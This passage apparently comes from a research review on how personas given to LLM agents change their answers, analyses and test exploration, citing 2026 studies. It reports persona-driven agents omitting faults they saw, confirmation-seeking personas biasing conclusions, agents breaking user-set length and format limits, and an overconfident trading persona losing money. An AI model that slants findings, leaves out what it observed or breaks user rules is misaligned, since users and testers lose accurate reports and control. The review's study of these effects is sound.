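A persona can change what an agent's answers include without making them incorrect. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, built 17 characters on the same model and gave them the same 15 prompts. All answered the factual questions correctly. But when asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only one character, an advanced physics student, added that computers can give a slightly different result because of how they store decimals.

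Advice varied in a similar way. A sceptical character and an earnest one were both asked about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. Both recommended a calm, direct conversation, but only the sceptic also suggested collecting evidence before going to a manager. Brennan and Cheong ran each prompt once per character, within one long conversation, so some of these differences may be due to chance or to earlier answers.

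For an exploring agent, an omission like this can matter as much as an error. If two agents see a flashcard app save a card to the wrong deck and only one reports it, the other leaves the tester unaware of the fault, even though both have the same screen coverage.

Brennan and Cheong also designed six personas that search an archive of about 6,900 documents. Each has rules for writing queries and ranking results, and a description of what to ignore. The "network mapper", for example, gives low priority to work by a single author. An earlier set included a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner, but they realised that both would probably search for the same things. They have not yet reported figures for how much the personas' results overlap.

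In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured how personas affect conclusions by having four models analyse three datasets in almost 5,000 runs, each testing a fixed hypothesis. Runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the most sceptical one, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Prompts to look for analyses that would support it, which are instructions more than personas, produced the larger shifts.

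These prompts also made the work less reliable. An AI auditor rejected 23% of the runs with a neutral prompt and 57% of those with the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt. The conclusions still shifted among the runs that passed, so checking each report separately would not have revealed the bias.

An agent's report can change without the agent having looked in different places. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) compared agents with and without a stated priority, such as growth. Agents given a priority usually adopted it in their reports, but the only search or source measure that changed was the wording of one agent's searches. A tester therefore needs both the report and the record of the run to know whether a persona affected exploration.

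### When the cost is acceptable

A failed run usually matters less in testing than when an agent is doing a task for a user. If a quarter of runs with personas end early, a tester who starts 12 can still expect nine to finish, but a user who sends an agent to book a train ticket has a one-in-four chance of not getting it. Testers may even want odd behaviour, because an agent that enters a return date before the departure date may find a fault.

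However, more runs don't help if the failures are systematic. If a persona always avoids the export function, a tester has to test it with another persona or none. Some rules, such as a ban on real payments, must also hold in every run. Given how often personas interfered with explicit rules in the paired evaluation, blocking payments in the test copy of the app is safer than relying on the prompt.

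A component without the persona can report what the exploring agent found. In DroidAgent, the Observer and Reflector summarise what happened without receiving the persona profile. This can't recover anything the agent never looked at because of its persona, but it should reduce the risk that the persona also distorts the account of what the agent saw. None of these studies measured how much it helps.

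Personas made models break the kinds of limits users often set, such as a maximum length or a required format. Users may also have money at stake, and the overconfident Gemini trader in the share simulation bought Tesla every day and lost about 9%. A persona may still be worthwhile when a user wants expert detail and can check the answer. But Ji and colleagues did not test asking for trade-offs, unusual cases and a complete procedure without a persona, so it is unclear whether the persona is needed.
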